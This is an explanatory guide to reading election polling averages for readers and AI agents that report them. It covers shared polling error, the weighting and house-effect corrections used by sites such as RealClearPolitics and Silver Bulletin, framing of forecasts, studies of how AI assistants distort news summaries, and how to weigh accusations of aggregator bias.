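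Pollsters share errors because they share methods and difficulties. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that firms struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to predict who will vote. In 2026 one suspected cause of shared error was adjusting samples to match the 2024 result. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, published before the election, argued that some people who had voted for Trump and since soured on him were telling pollsters they hadn't voted for him. A pollster who trusts those answers sees too few Trump voters in the sample and gives extra weight to the ones who still admit to it, which makes the sample too Republican. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated the effect at 2 points, or 1 point on more cautious assumptions.

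Morris puts more blame on the rules for identifying likely voters, and has some good evidence. In Morris's own surveys, which adjusted for the 2024 vote, the people who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris by 5.2 points in 2024, and the people who actually turned out had backed her by about 5. So the surveys had reached roughly the right mix of past Trump and Harris voters, but many firms then misjudged which respondents would vote when they applied their turnout models. Morris concedes that this test would not detect a problem if former Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to answer surveys. Under either explanation, the error came from a step that many firms shared, so adding more of those firms to an average would not have helped.

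### Four ways to average the same polls

FiveThirtyEight has closed, and *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts* (Rakich, 2026) counts more sites than ever in its place, each with slightly different rules. RealClearPolitics has the simplest rules. It takes a plain average of the recent polls it has chosen, without weighting them by sample size or date or adjusting for house effects, according to *RealClearPolitics*, a guide from PollyVote, a project that combines forecasts. Decision Desk HQ's *Polling Methodology* describes a method that is nearly as simple but excludes almost no polls. Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne both weight the polls and adjust their results.

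| | RealClearPolitics | Decision Desk HQ | Silver Bulletin | FiftyPlusOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster's quality | Ignored | Ignored | Affects weight | Affects weight |
| Sample size | Ignored | Ignored | Affects weight, with diminishing returns | Affects weight |
| Date | Recent polls, counted equally | Affects weight | Affects weight | Affects weight |
| House effects | Left in | Left in | Subtracted in part or almost in full | Subtracted |

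plusminus4's *How Our Polling Averages Work*, from a much smaller site, is useful because it publishes the actual numbers. Each poll's weight includes the square root of its sample size. The site deducts 5% for every grade by which the pollster falls short of an A+, gives ungraded firms a factor of 0.65, and halves the weight of each poll if a firm releases two within three weeks. Take two equally recent polls of likely voters. A survey of 1,600 people by an A+ firm gets a weight of 40. A survey of 400 people by an ungraded firm, one of two it released that fortnight, gets 20 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 6.5. The first counts six times as much as the second, whereas in a plain average they would count the same.

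The error formula supports weighting polls by the square root of their sample size. Quadrupling a sample of 1,100 cuts the noise variance from 9 to 2.25 and leaves the house variance at 4. The total falls from 13 to 6.25, so the larger poll should get about twice the weight of the smaller one. Silver Bulletin likewise finds that sample size matters less in practice than in theory.

Several sites limit the influence of firms that publish very often. FiftyPlusOne divides each poll's weight by the square root of the number of polls the firm has released in that race in three weeks, so four polls count as two. Silver Bulletin caps a firm's total weight. Decision Desk HQ merges a campaign's later internal polls with its first one. These rules all apply to a single firm or campaign, so five firms that release one poll each won't trigger any of them. If those five share a lean, only an adjustment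 to their results or a low quality rating will limit their effect.

### A flood, with and without correction

Suppose ten polls from neutral firms average a tie. Five party-aligned pollsters then publish one poll each, and each is 3 points better for the Republican. The aligned polls are a third of the total, so a plain average moves by 1 point. Here is how far other treatments let it move if the weights stay equal:

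| Treatment of the polls | Shift towards the Republican |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all fifteen | 1.0 |
| Move each aligned poll back by 1 point | 0.7 |
| Move each aligned poll back by 1.7 points | 0.4 |
| Subtract house effects measured against the ten neutral polls | 0 |
| Subtract house effects measured against all fifteen polls | 1.0 |

FiftyPlusOne corrects polls with partisan sponsors by 1 point, and Silver Bulletin corrects them by 1.7 points. FiftyPlusOne applies its correction on top of any house effect. Silver Bulletin uses its figure as a starting assumption about the national House vote and replaces it with the polling firm's measured house effect as evidence comes in.

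The last row of the table shows a house-effect correction that leaves the average unchanged. Measured against the average of all fifteen polls, the aligned firms look 2 points too Republican and the neutral firms look 1 point too Democratic. Subtracting those amounts puts every poll at a 1-point Republican lead, the same as the plain average. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so subtracting them can't change the average.

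A correction needs a reference point other than the average it is meant to correct. Silver Bulletin gives highly rated firms more influence over the reference point and, for the national House vote, leaves out polls with partisan sponsors. It then adjusts the polls, recomputes the average and measures the house effects again, repeating these steps until the result stops improving. FiftyPlusOne compares each firm with the average in every race the firm has polled. That should help when a firm also polls states with few aligned pollsters, because almost all of its tilt shows up there.

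Polls from new firms are harder to correct. When a firm has polled a race only once or twice, Silver Bulletin subtracts just a small fraction of its apparent house effect, since the difference may be noise. That is sensible for one unfamiliar firm, but if five new firms shared a lean, most of it would remain in their adjusted results unless the site classified them as partisan. Silver Bulletin automatically classifies Trafalgar and Rasmussen as partisan because, it says, both have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it. So the more sophisticated average still depends on an editor's judgment about which firms are partisan.

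A site can avoid measuring house effects by taking the median, the middle poll when they are sorted by margin. *A nonpartisan statistical approach to Rasmussen data*, from a Princeton University election site, gives an example with five polls in which candidate A leads by 2, 4, 0, 3 and 1 points. The mean and the median are both 2. If the last poll instead has candidate B ahead by 4, the mean drops to 1 and the median stays at 2. The median works very well against one extreme poll, but it does little against the flood of aligned polls described above. If the polls are normally distributed around their averages with a standard deviation of 3 points, five aligned polls out of fifteen move the median by nearly a full point too.

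### The limits of correction

A site measures house effects by comparing pollsters with each other, so the shared error drops out of the comparison:

(B + h) − B = h.

The site estimates a firm's house effect by comparing its polls with other firms' polls, so the estimate doesn't show how accurate any of them are. If every other firm overstates the Republicans by 3 points and one firm gets the race right, the accurate firm appears to have a 3-point house effect in favour of the Democrats. A full correction would then make its polls as wrong as everyone else's. Something like this may have happened in 2026. AtlasIntel's last national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, close to the result and 5 points above Silver Bulletin's average. If the firm's earlier polls differed from the others by as much, a house-effect correction would have moved its figures away from the actual result.

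The reference point can also move. If the numbers in the flood were reversed, with ten aligned firms and five neutral ones, the plain average would show the Republican 2 points ahead, and the neutral firms would look 2 points too Democratic. A site that used this average as its reference would wrongly shift the neutral firms' accurate polls 2 points toward the Republican. Leaving partisan-sponsored polls out of the reference point prevents this only if the site can identify them.

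A site can reduce part of the shared error when it knows the cause. For instance, polls of all registered voters may consistently favor one party more than polls of likely voters do. Some pollsters publish both versions of the same survey, which lets a site measure the difference and adjust other polls for it. Silver reports that in early August 2026 this adjustment raised the Democrats' lead in the national House vote from about 6.5 points to about 8. Silver Bulletin uses the adjusted figure in its election forecast and the unadjusted one in its ordinary average, so an agent could find either number on the site.

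The uncertainty bands on a chart may not cover shared error either. Silver Bulletin's bands show where it expects 90% of new polls to fall. New polls will probably have the same shared error as the old ones, so the band can be narrow and still miss the election result. FiftyPlusOne accounts for shared error in its model of who would win Congress. It simulates thousands of elections and in each one shifts every race in the same direction by a random amount. This adds uncertainty to the forecast without assuming which party the polls have underestimated.

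### RealClearPolitics' correction for past misses

In 2022 RealClearPolitics tried to remove the shared error by predicting it. As The Patriot Post (2022) described the method, the site took the polls' errors in each state in 2016, 2018 and 2020, averaged them, and applied the result to the current polling average. Ellis (2022), in *Intriguing “Real Clear” Projections Show the GOP Winning the Senate*, listed the figures in late October:

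| Senate race | Polling average | Correction towards the Republican | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Democrat +1.3 | 3.9 | Republican +2.6 |
| New Hampshire | Democrat +3.6 | 5.4 | Republican +1.8 |
| Arizona | Democrat +2.5 | 1.6 | Democrat +0.9 |

The site projected a Republican Senate majority of 53 to 47. Democrats won all three of these races and kept the Senate. In Pennsylvania, where Fetterman won by about five points, the correction increased the error from less than 4 points to more than 7.

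The projections didn't follow the formula consistently. Ellis noticed that RealClearPolitics predicted a Democratic win in New Hampshire, where its adjusted figure favoured the Republican, and a Republican win in Arizona, where the adjusted figure favoured the Democrat. In Nevada the correction should have put the Democrat narrowly ahead, but the table showed the Republican ahead. Split Ticket called the adjustment a "double-unskew" because it thought the site had already picked polls that were too favourable to Republicans.

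The idea had some evidence behind it. Arizona's polls in 2020 gave the Democrat, Mark Kelly, an average lead of 6.6 points, and he won by about 2. But polling errors have not repeated reliably enough to make such a correction worthwhile. Using Senate polls since 1998, Morris (2026) tested whether the average error of the previous four cycles predicted the next one. Among polls taken by the end of August, a past tilt of 1 point towards the Democrats was associated with a tilt of 0.57 points in the next cycle. The standard error was 0.38, so the data are consistent with no relationship.

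Subtracting the past error would have improved the August averages in nine of 14 cycles but worsened the Election Day averages in ten of 14. In August 2014, for example, past errors suggested that polls were understating the Democrats by 2 points, but the polls turned out to be overstating them by 7. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, a competitor of RealClearPolitics, but the test doesn't depend on either site's method. The test doesn't show whether a smaller correction, such as half of the past error, would do better than none.

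Correcting for past errors would also have failed in the 2026 midterms. Pasek and colleagues put the signed errors across all offices at +0.1 in 2018, +4.6 in 2020, −0.6 in 2022 and +2.7 in 2024, an average of +1.7. If a site had subtracted 1.7 points from its 2026 averages, its miss would have grown from 3.5 points to about 5.2, and subtracting half as much would also have made the miss worse.

Part of the explanation is that pollsters react to their own mistakes. Split Ticket made this argument in 2024, and Rothschild suggests that efforts to stop underestimating Republicans may have helped cause the 2026 error. There could still be a more lasting cause. Pasek and colleagues note that polls overstated the Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, which is rare, and that Trump was on the ballot each time. They don't know whether the pattern will continue without him.

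### The case for the plain average

Decision Desk HQ defends simple averages by arguing that every adjustment involves subjective decisions, which sites sometimes make without enough data to prefer one option over another. A reader with the list of polls can also recompute a simple average in a minute and run a leave-out test. To check Silver Bulletin's figure, the reader would also need its pollster ratings, smoothing settings and every house effect.

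In an ordinary race, a simple average appears to be nearly as accurate as one corrected for house effects, because house effects in a varied group of polls mostly cancel out. Under the error formula, with ten polls from different firms and a shared error of 3 points, removing every house effect perfectly would reduce the typical error only from 3.2 points to 3.1.

Pollsters' leans stop cancelling out when firms with the same lean supply a large share of the polls. In the example above, the plain average was off by a point, and a good correction would have removed most of that. Whether the correction improves the final figure depends on the direction of the shared error. Pasek and colleagues found that Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024 but not in 2022, when polls didn't overstate the Democrats.

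Plain averages also have trouble measuring change. If the five aligned firms publish polls this week after publishing none last week, the average moves by a point even though no voter has changed their mind. An agent that reports "the Republican has gained a point" would be mistaking a change in which firms polled for a change in opinion. Corrected averages handle this better, provided the site has already estimated the firms' house effects.

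A plain average also involves judgment. Decision Desk HQ excludes one pollster by name, gives older polls more influence in races with few polls, and switches entirely to a smooth curve once a race has 15 polls. Still, it admits nearly every public poll that discloses its methods, which leaves its editors little room to favour a side. RealClearPolitics uses even simpler arithmetic, but its editors choose which recent polls to include.

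## Framing: how the result is presented

Framing is a choice of words, comparison or emphasis that changes what a reader concludes from the same figures. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from two summaries of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. A human writer listed the animals whose meat had ended up in burgers and sausages, while a language model wrote of a growing scandal. Both summaries can be accurate, so fact-checking won't reveal the difference in framing.

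### Averages, forecasts and market prices

The most basic framing mistake with election figures is to present one kind of number as another. A polling average estimates the share of voters who support each candidate now, while a forecast estimates each candidate's chance of winning. Rakich notes that a candidate with 51% in the polls may have a 75% chance of winning. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on the outcome, provide a third kind of number.

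| | Polling average | Forecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Polls | Polls, plus information such as fundraising and how the state usually votes | Users' bets |
| What 59% means | A lead of 59 to 41, or 18 points | The candidate loses about 41 times in 100 | Bettors pay about 59 cents for a contract worth $1 if the candidate wins |
| How to check it | Compare it with the result | See whether events given a 59% chance happen about 59% of the time | The same as for a forecast |

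Some forecasters also use market prices as an input. An agent that cites such a forecast and a market as two separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice.

A lead can be converted into a rough probability. Suppose the average's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ points. A candidate who leads by L points then has a chance of winning of

Φ(L/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

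| Lead in the average | Chance of winning if σ = 3 | Chance of winning if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 57% | 54% |
| 1 point | 63% | 58% |
| 2 points | 75% | 66% |
| 5 points | 95% | 84% |
| 18 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rakich's example fits the third row, since 51% to 49% is a lead of 2 points.

On Election Day in 2022, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Republicans a 59% chance of winning control of the Senate. An agent that reported this as a 59–41 lead would make a nearly even contest look like a landslide. The 59% is the probability of winning enough of dozens of separate races to control the Senate, not a share of the vote. W. Joseph Campbell, in an article republished by Nieman Lab, recalls Nate Silver writing that 59% was enough of an edge to bet on the Republicans at even money. Such a bet earns 18 cents per dollar on average (0.59 − 0.41) but loses 41% of the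 time. Democrats kept the Senate, but that result alone is little evidence of whether the forecast was good.

The word "leading" adds to the confusion. Rakich imagines readers asking why James Talarico was leading in one forecast of the 2026 Texas Senate race and the Republican, Ken Paxton, in another. In a forecast, "leading" means having more than a 50% chance of winning. If one site gives Talarico a 52% chance and another gives him 48%, the forecasts are almost the same even though they show different leaders.

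### How the "red wave" outran the polls

FiveThirtyEight's final average for the national House vote in 2022 had Republicans ahead by just 1.2 points. Split Ticket argues that anyone who read the averages without the commentary would have considered a 51-seat Democratic majority in the Senate very plausible. Many commentators expected a Republican sweep anyway. They assumed polls would underestimate Republicans again, as in 2016 and 2020, so they believed the polls that were good for Republicans and explained away the rest. The president's party also usually does badly in midterms. And many pundits lived in New York, Florida or California, where Republicans did do better than they did nationally.

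Split Ticket's best example is a *New York Times* headline about polls of four competitive House districts, published in late October. Democrats were ahead or tied in all four, with a comfortable lead in a district that Trump had carried and a landslide lead in another, but the paper's first headline presented the results as a sign of Republican strength. Comparing the polls with earlier results in those districts might justify that headline, but a reader who saw nothing else would not have known that Republicans weren't ahead in any of them. Agents that work from a headline and a short excerpt could easily miss this too.

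The Senate polls did shift late in the race, so commentators had real movement to report. But a party can gain a few points and still be behind, and stories about momentum tend to leave out where the candidates stand.

RealClearPolitics probably made things worse by projecting a 53–47 Republican Senate, because a seat count doesn't show how likely the result is. Readers can't tell a slight favourite from a near certainty. Stating the probability may not help much. Campbell thinks FiveThirtyEight's hedged forecast, a 59% chance of a Republican Senate, did little to dampen expectations of a wave.

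### The right winner and the right margin

Picking the winner is a poor measure of a poll's accuracy, though people often judge polls by it. In Pennsylvania in 2024, Silver Bulletin's average had Harris ahead by 0.6 points and Trump won by 1.7, an error of 2.3 points. In Texas in 2026, RealClearPolitics' average had the right leader, Talarico, but missed by 9.5 points. Counting correct winners would rank the Texas average higher, although its error was about four times as large.

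The choice of measure also affects how people remember a whole election. Silver called 2022 one of the most accurate years ever for polling. Campbell replied that RealClearPolitics' averages had missed the margin by more than 4 points in six key Senate races. In four of those (Colorado, Florida, New Hampshire and Washington) the incumbent won easily, so a forecast could be far off on the margin and still name the right winner. Trafalgar got both the winner and the margin wrong in New Hampshire, where its last poll had the Republican narrowly ahead and he lost by 9 points.

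When an agent reports a narrow lead without the average's usual error, many readers will take it to mean that the candidate is going to win. "Talarico leads by 1 point" may correctly describe an average, but a candidate with that lead loses about four times in ten, according to the table above. An agent can prevent this misreading by adding a clause about the error, for example "ahead by 1 point in an average that often misses by 3 or more."

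### How AI assistants summarise the news

Agents add their own framing when they turn sources into an answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of this, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time.

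| Share of answers with a significant problem | All broadcasters, 2025 | BBC only, 2024 | BBC only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 14% | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion not distinguished from fact | 6% | 12% | 3% |

Sourcing was the most common problem overall, at 31%. In another 6% of the answers that drew on a broadcaster's reporting, the assistant added a value judgement that wasn't in the cited source.

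Missing context can reverse the meaning of a correct number. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. Researchers had investigated only 29 of those events in detail and found an effect in 25, or 86%. After the Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini reported that the death toll could exceed 10,000 but left out the probability.

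In an answer to Radio-Canada, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how Trump had calculated tariffs as established fact, although several economists had rejected it.

These percentages should be read with some caution. The journalists judged how the assistants handled their own employers' work, and each question included an instruction to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and some of that spread may come from stricter raters. The improvement at the BBC looks real, especially since its first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants. But it is based on only a few hundred answers, and the method changed slightly between rounds.

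No one seems to have repeated the full test. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Newer systems are better at facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026, and the best four got more than 90% right. But when the researchers added a subtle false premise to the questions, accuracy among models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A user who asks why a candidate is pulling ahead, when that candidate is behind, might therefore get a fluent explanation of a nonexistent lead.

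Chatbots do better when the false premise is well-known propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers have often already written about stories like these, which probably makes them easier to catch than a small error in an ordinary question.

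### Lost qualifications and missing speakers

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a claim. They asked five models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings so that they could run in the *New York Times*. Another model compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. Depending on the model, 44% to 75% of the rewrites differed in certainty from the original. Across all the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Some dropped the hedges and used stronger verbs such as "discovered."

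The five models were small or fairly old. People often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain, but the model that did the judging matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did. Human writers also exaggerate. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite found that around 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated as they passed through the media.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse, and a poll result may go through an aggregator and a news story before an agent summarises it. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Prompt instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. One reason may be that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, according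 to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026).

Models also drop the name of whoever made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the American TikTok ban. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents didn't support. The models rarely invented names or numbers. More often they stated attributed opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok at a hearing. The sample is small and one person coded all the answers, so the study better shows what kind of mistake models make than how often they make it. For polling, the equivalent would be turning "the campaign says its poll shows a tie" into "the race is tied."

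### Tone and political direction

A model can also change the tone of a text without favouring a side. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or old models summarise 1,000 news interviews. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different sentiment from the original. Each model made some neutral interviews sound negative, but it made a slightly larger number of negative interviews sound neutral. These changes look more like noise than a consistent shift in one direction.

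Human journalists also frame political news, so their summaries are not a neutral baseline. Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 summaries by 27 older systems and estimated that about 53% of the human-written political summaries contained framing. Nearly all the larger models had a higher rate. The labels record only whether a summary has a frame, not which party benefits.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did measure which way answers leaned. They gave 3,135 political prompts to four models with web search in May 2026. AI judges used rules written by journalists and policy experts to decide whether each answer was neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. The last column below gives the largest share of all answers that could have leaned in the model's usual direction, assuming that every non-neutral answer leaned one way or the other.

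| Model | No false claims | Neutral | Direction of non-neutral answers | Maximum share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right | 24% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left | 24% |

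Getting the facts right evidently doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate of the four, but a quarter of its answers failed the neutrality test.

The results can be framed to support either side. A critic could accurately write that GPT-5.5 leans left 15 times as often as right, and a defender could just as accurately write that at least three quarters of its answers don't lean left. The prompts also include deliberately loaded questions, so ordinary users may see fewer failures. The experts agreed fairly well about neutrality, but Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are debatable, and they have not published them in full.

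### When a political label helps

An agent could warn readers about framing by labeling a source, as in "the conservative aggregator RealClearPolitics." This helps most when a publisher hides its politics. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of them, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that imitated a local news outlet, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the finding. Still, a reader would want to know that a political network was behind what looked like a local paper.

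A label is much less useful when attached to a polling average. A reader who is told that a "conservative aggregator" has Talarico ahead by 2.6 points will probably assume that his real lead is bigger. In Texas that would have been a good guess. In 2024, when the national polls overstated Harris's support, the same reasoning would have made the estimate worse. The reader can't tell from the label how the site's politics would affect the number, or by how much. The description "a plain average of recent polls chosen by the site's editors" is hardly longer and shows the reader where bias could enter.

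Rakich's guide describes The Argument, which hosts Split Ticket's forecast, as openly center-left and lists what goes into the forecast. It also mentions that Decision Desk HQ's director of data science founded a Republican-aligned firm and sold it in 2021. An agent that labels sources should be just as consistent. If it calls RealClearPolitics conservative but cites The Argument without a label, readers will probably assume that The Argument is neutral.

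## What an accusation of bias is worth as evidence

A label such as "conservative aggregator" often begins as a critic's accusation, and an agent will probably find such an accusation against any well-known aggregator it looks up. The agent should treat the accusation as evidence of bias only to the extent that critics accuse biased sites more often than unbiased ones.

### How far an accusation should move an estimate

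Suppose that 30% of prominent aggregators are biased, meaning that their editors choose or weight inputs in a way that consistently favours one party. Suppose also that critics accuse 95% of the biased aggregators and 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 aggregators, critics would accuse 285 of the 300 biased ones and 560 of the 700 unbiased ones. About 34% of the 845 accused aggregators would then be biased, so an accusation raises the probability that an aggregator is biased by only about 4 percentage points.

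The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if biased) / P(evidence if not biased).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For the accusation it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which is weak evidence because a ratio of 1 would leave the odds of bias unchanged. A leave-out test can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose that removing the disputed inputs noticeably shifts the average at 70% of biased sites and 10% of unbiased ones. A shift then has a ratio of 7, and no shift has a ratio of 30/90, or one third.

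| Estimate at the start | After the accusation | If the test then finds a shift | If the test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 48% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 78% | 15% |
| 60% | 64% | 93% | 37% |

The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But as long as critics accuse nearly every prominent site, an accusation can't change the estimate much. The lack of one would change it more, since with these numbers a prominent site that nobody accuses has only a 10% chance of being biased. That doesn't apply to a small site that critics have never looked at.

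An agent that searches the web can also mistake repeated accusations for independent ones. Ten independent accusations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 70%, but ten pages that repeat one such accusation would raise it only to 34%.

### Nate Silver's charge in 2008

In September 2008 Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight was a few months old, accused RealClearPolitics of choosing polls that favoured the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain. A week earlier, after a long talk with RealClearPolitics co-founder John McIntyre, Silver had defended the site for leaving out a daily tracking poll. He changed his view when RealClearPolitics brought back American Research Group, a pollster it had in effect banned for months after an erratic run in the primaries. RealClearPolitics had ignored the firm's recent polls of all 50 states, but started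 using it again when new polls of North Carolina, Virginia and Nevada came out unusually well for McCain.

An online forum kept a copy of Silver's post under the title *Nate Silver Exposes RCP for Skewing Results Toward McCain*. The post lists six more decisions that helped Republicans. In Virginia, for example, three firms had polled at about the same time, and RCP left out the one with the best numbers for Barack Obama. In Alaska, RCP ignored a local firm's poll that showed a 3-point race, then used the same firm's next poll, which had McCain ahead by 19.

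An accuser who cites specific polls risks being proved wrong, because anyone can look them up. *Don't overly rely on Real Clear Politics*, published that June on Daily Kos, a site for Democratic activists, called RealClearPolitics conservative in emphasis and ideology, and gave as an example a headline about Libertarians breaking a tie. Polls could not confirm or refute that charge, so making it did not carry the same risk.

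Still, Silver's seven examples are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose them from a much larger number of decisions. If he had picked them at random and each decision were a coin toss, all seven would favour Republicans only once in 128 tries. But a neutral site that made 200 close calls would make about 100 in the Republicans' favour, and a critic could choose seven of those. A fair test would take every poll released that month and compare the ones the site used with the ones it left out.

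Silver also stood to gain, since FiveThirtyEight competed for the same readers. People with something to gain are likely to make a charge whether or not it is true, which pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Silver criticized rivals without Republican sympathies too. Wang (2008), in *Obama’s continuing rise, and a criticism from Silver*, answered Silver's remark that Wang's poll-based estimate of the electoral vote addressed a "largely meaningless question." This makes rivalry a likelier motive than partisanship, though Silver's criticism could still be correct.

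By late October Silver had backed away from the charge and was describing a friendly rivalry. McIntyre said the site was a business with "no interest in screwing around with that for partisan purposes." Silver's retreat probably deserves more weight than McIntyre's denial, because Silver gave up a useful point against a competitor, while McIntyre would have denied the charge whether or not it was true.

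Obama supporters had meanwhile taken up the accusation. In a Daily Kos (2008) post, a writer who had until then considered RealClearPolitics fair asked why it had dropped national polls favourable to Obama from one Sunday's average. The writer's earlier trust in the site makes this complaint somewhat more credible than the one from June. After the election, a tally on Daily Kos (2008) showed that the site's final national average had overstated Obama's margin by 1.1 points, exactly as much as its rival Pollster.com's had. The tally used an early vote count, and a national average in November can't show what happened to state averages in September. But the result doesn't support the idea that the site was still helping McCain at the end.

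### Four kinds of charge

In November 2020 the *New York Times* published an article arguing that RealClearPolitics had turned sharply towards Trump. The article covered the site's donors, opinion pages, choice of stories and polling figures. Carl Cannon, the site's executive editor, replied to all of it.

| Target | What the *Times* reported | Cannon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and donors | An affiliated nonprofit was receiving more money from groups that wealthy conservatives support | The site had approached liberal donors too, and no donor was buying coverage |
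| Opinion pages | The site promoted unverified stories about Trump's opponents, some its own and some from conservative media | It publishes more liberal material in a week than the *Times* publishes conservative material in a year |
| Story selection | For days after the election it gave top billing to stories suggesting that Trump could still win | Only two of 374 front-page articles did this, and 16 came from the *Times* itself |
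| Figures | Its average included polls kinder to Trump, some of them from firms that didn't interview people by phone | Its average overstated Biden by 1.47 points across seven battleground states, and *Times* polls by 4.87 |

Cannon's count of headlines is useful but doesn't fully answer the complaint, which was about prominence. According to the Washington Examiner's *What is behind the simmering information war on polling*, a defence of the site, one of the two items was an opinion piece and the other ran in the breaking-news column between two stories about the transition to Biden. An agent could settle the question of prominence by recording which stories came first each day in saved copies of the front page.

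The reply about the figures compares an average of many pollsters with the polls of a single firm. The *Times* could also have been right about the polls even if Cannon was right about the accuracy. State polls overstated Biden by about 4 points in 2020, so a site that used polls more favorable to Trump would have come closer to the result.

An accusation of bias against one part of a site is also evidence about another part when the same people control both and can act on the same preference without anyone noticing. A donor who pays for articles can influence which articles appear. Donor funding is weaker evidence of bias in the polling average, because outsiders can recompute the average and an election eventually exposes its errors. Several journalists told the *Times* that the founders had never pressed them to slant a story. Their statements are some evidence against the accusation about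 articles but have little bearing on how anyone chose polls.

An agent can use what it learns about donors or opinion pages to decide where to start in the table of estimates. If it thinks conservative funding doubles the chance of a slanted average, it would start at 60% instead of 30%. It should then test the average itself, because none of this evidence is about the polls.

### Whether motive matters

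One objection is that an aggregator's motives don't affect whether its claims are true. The mean of five polls is the same whether a Republican or a Democrat calculates it, and philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy.

That is correct for anything the reader can check. When the reader can't check, they have to rely on someone's word, and people with a motive to mislead are less trustworthy. The table shows both effects. People who started at 30% and 60% are 30 points apart before any test and 15 points apart after a test that finds a shift. A perfect test would close the gap.

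RealClearPolitics takes a plain average of the polls it lists, so its editors' politics can affect the choice of polls but not the arithmetic. Outsiders can check that choice only by collecting the missing polls. Readers of sites that adjust their polls have to trust the adjustments. In Racket News' *How America's Accurate Election Polls Were Covered Up* (2024), McIntyre said that rival averages "are really models, but they don't call them that." The complaint has some merit, since readers can rarely reproduce every rating and correction. But those sites usually publish the rules behind their corrections, and a published rule leaves editors less freedom than a case-by-case choice.

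### The *Times* report of 2024

On October 31, 2024, five days before the election, the *Times* wrote about RealClearPolitics again in an article about why the right expected Trump to win easily. According to *How Elites Got the Election Wrong—and Ignored Those Predicting Trump’s Win* (Puzder, 2024), the newspaper objected that the site treats all polls equally and includes some that other aggregators reject.

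The two sides agreed on much of this. McIntyre told Racket News that if a pollster's survey falls within the site's time window, "we put it in our average and we don't weight it." The newspaper would have reported the same method whether or not the site was biased, so that part of the charge has a likelihood ratio of 1. They disagreed about motive. The *Times* quoted a source who thought the site's incentive wasn't necessarily to get things right, and McIntyre thought the newspaper was faulting the site for refusing to skew its results.

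The newspaper also wrongly reported that the site's map showed Trump winning every swing state. It published a correction, because the map gave him five of the seven. Trump won all seven. The mistake gives readers a reason to check the article's other details, but even a correct map wouldn't show that the site chose its polls fairly.

In a *New York Post* article that the conservative Heritage Foundation republished, Puzder compared the final national polling averages. The *Times* had Harris ahead by 1 point and RealClearPolitics had her ahead by 0.1. Trump won by about 1.7 points, so the *Times* was off by 2.7 points and RealClearPolitics by 1.8. Puzder describes this 0.9-point difference as RealClearPolitics being about 33% more accurate.

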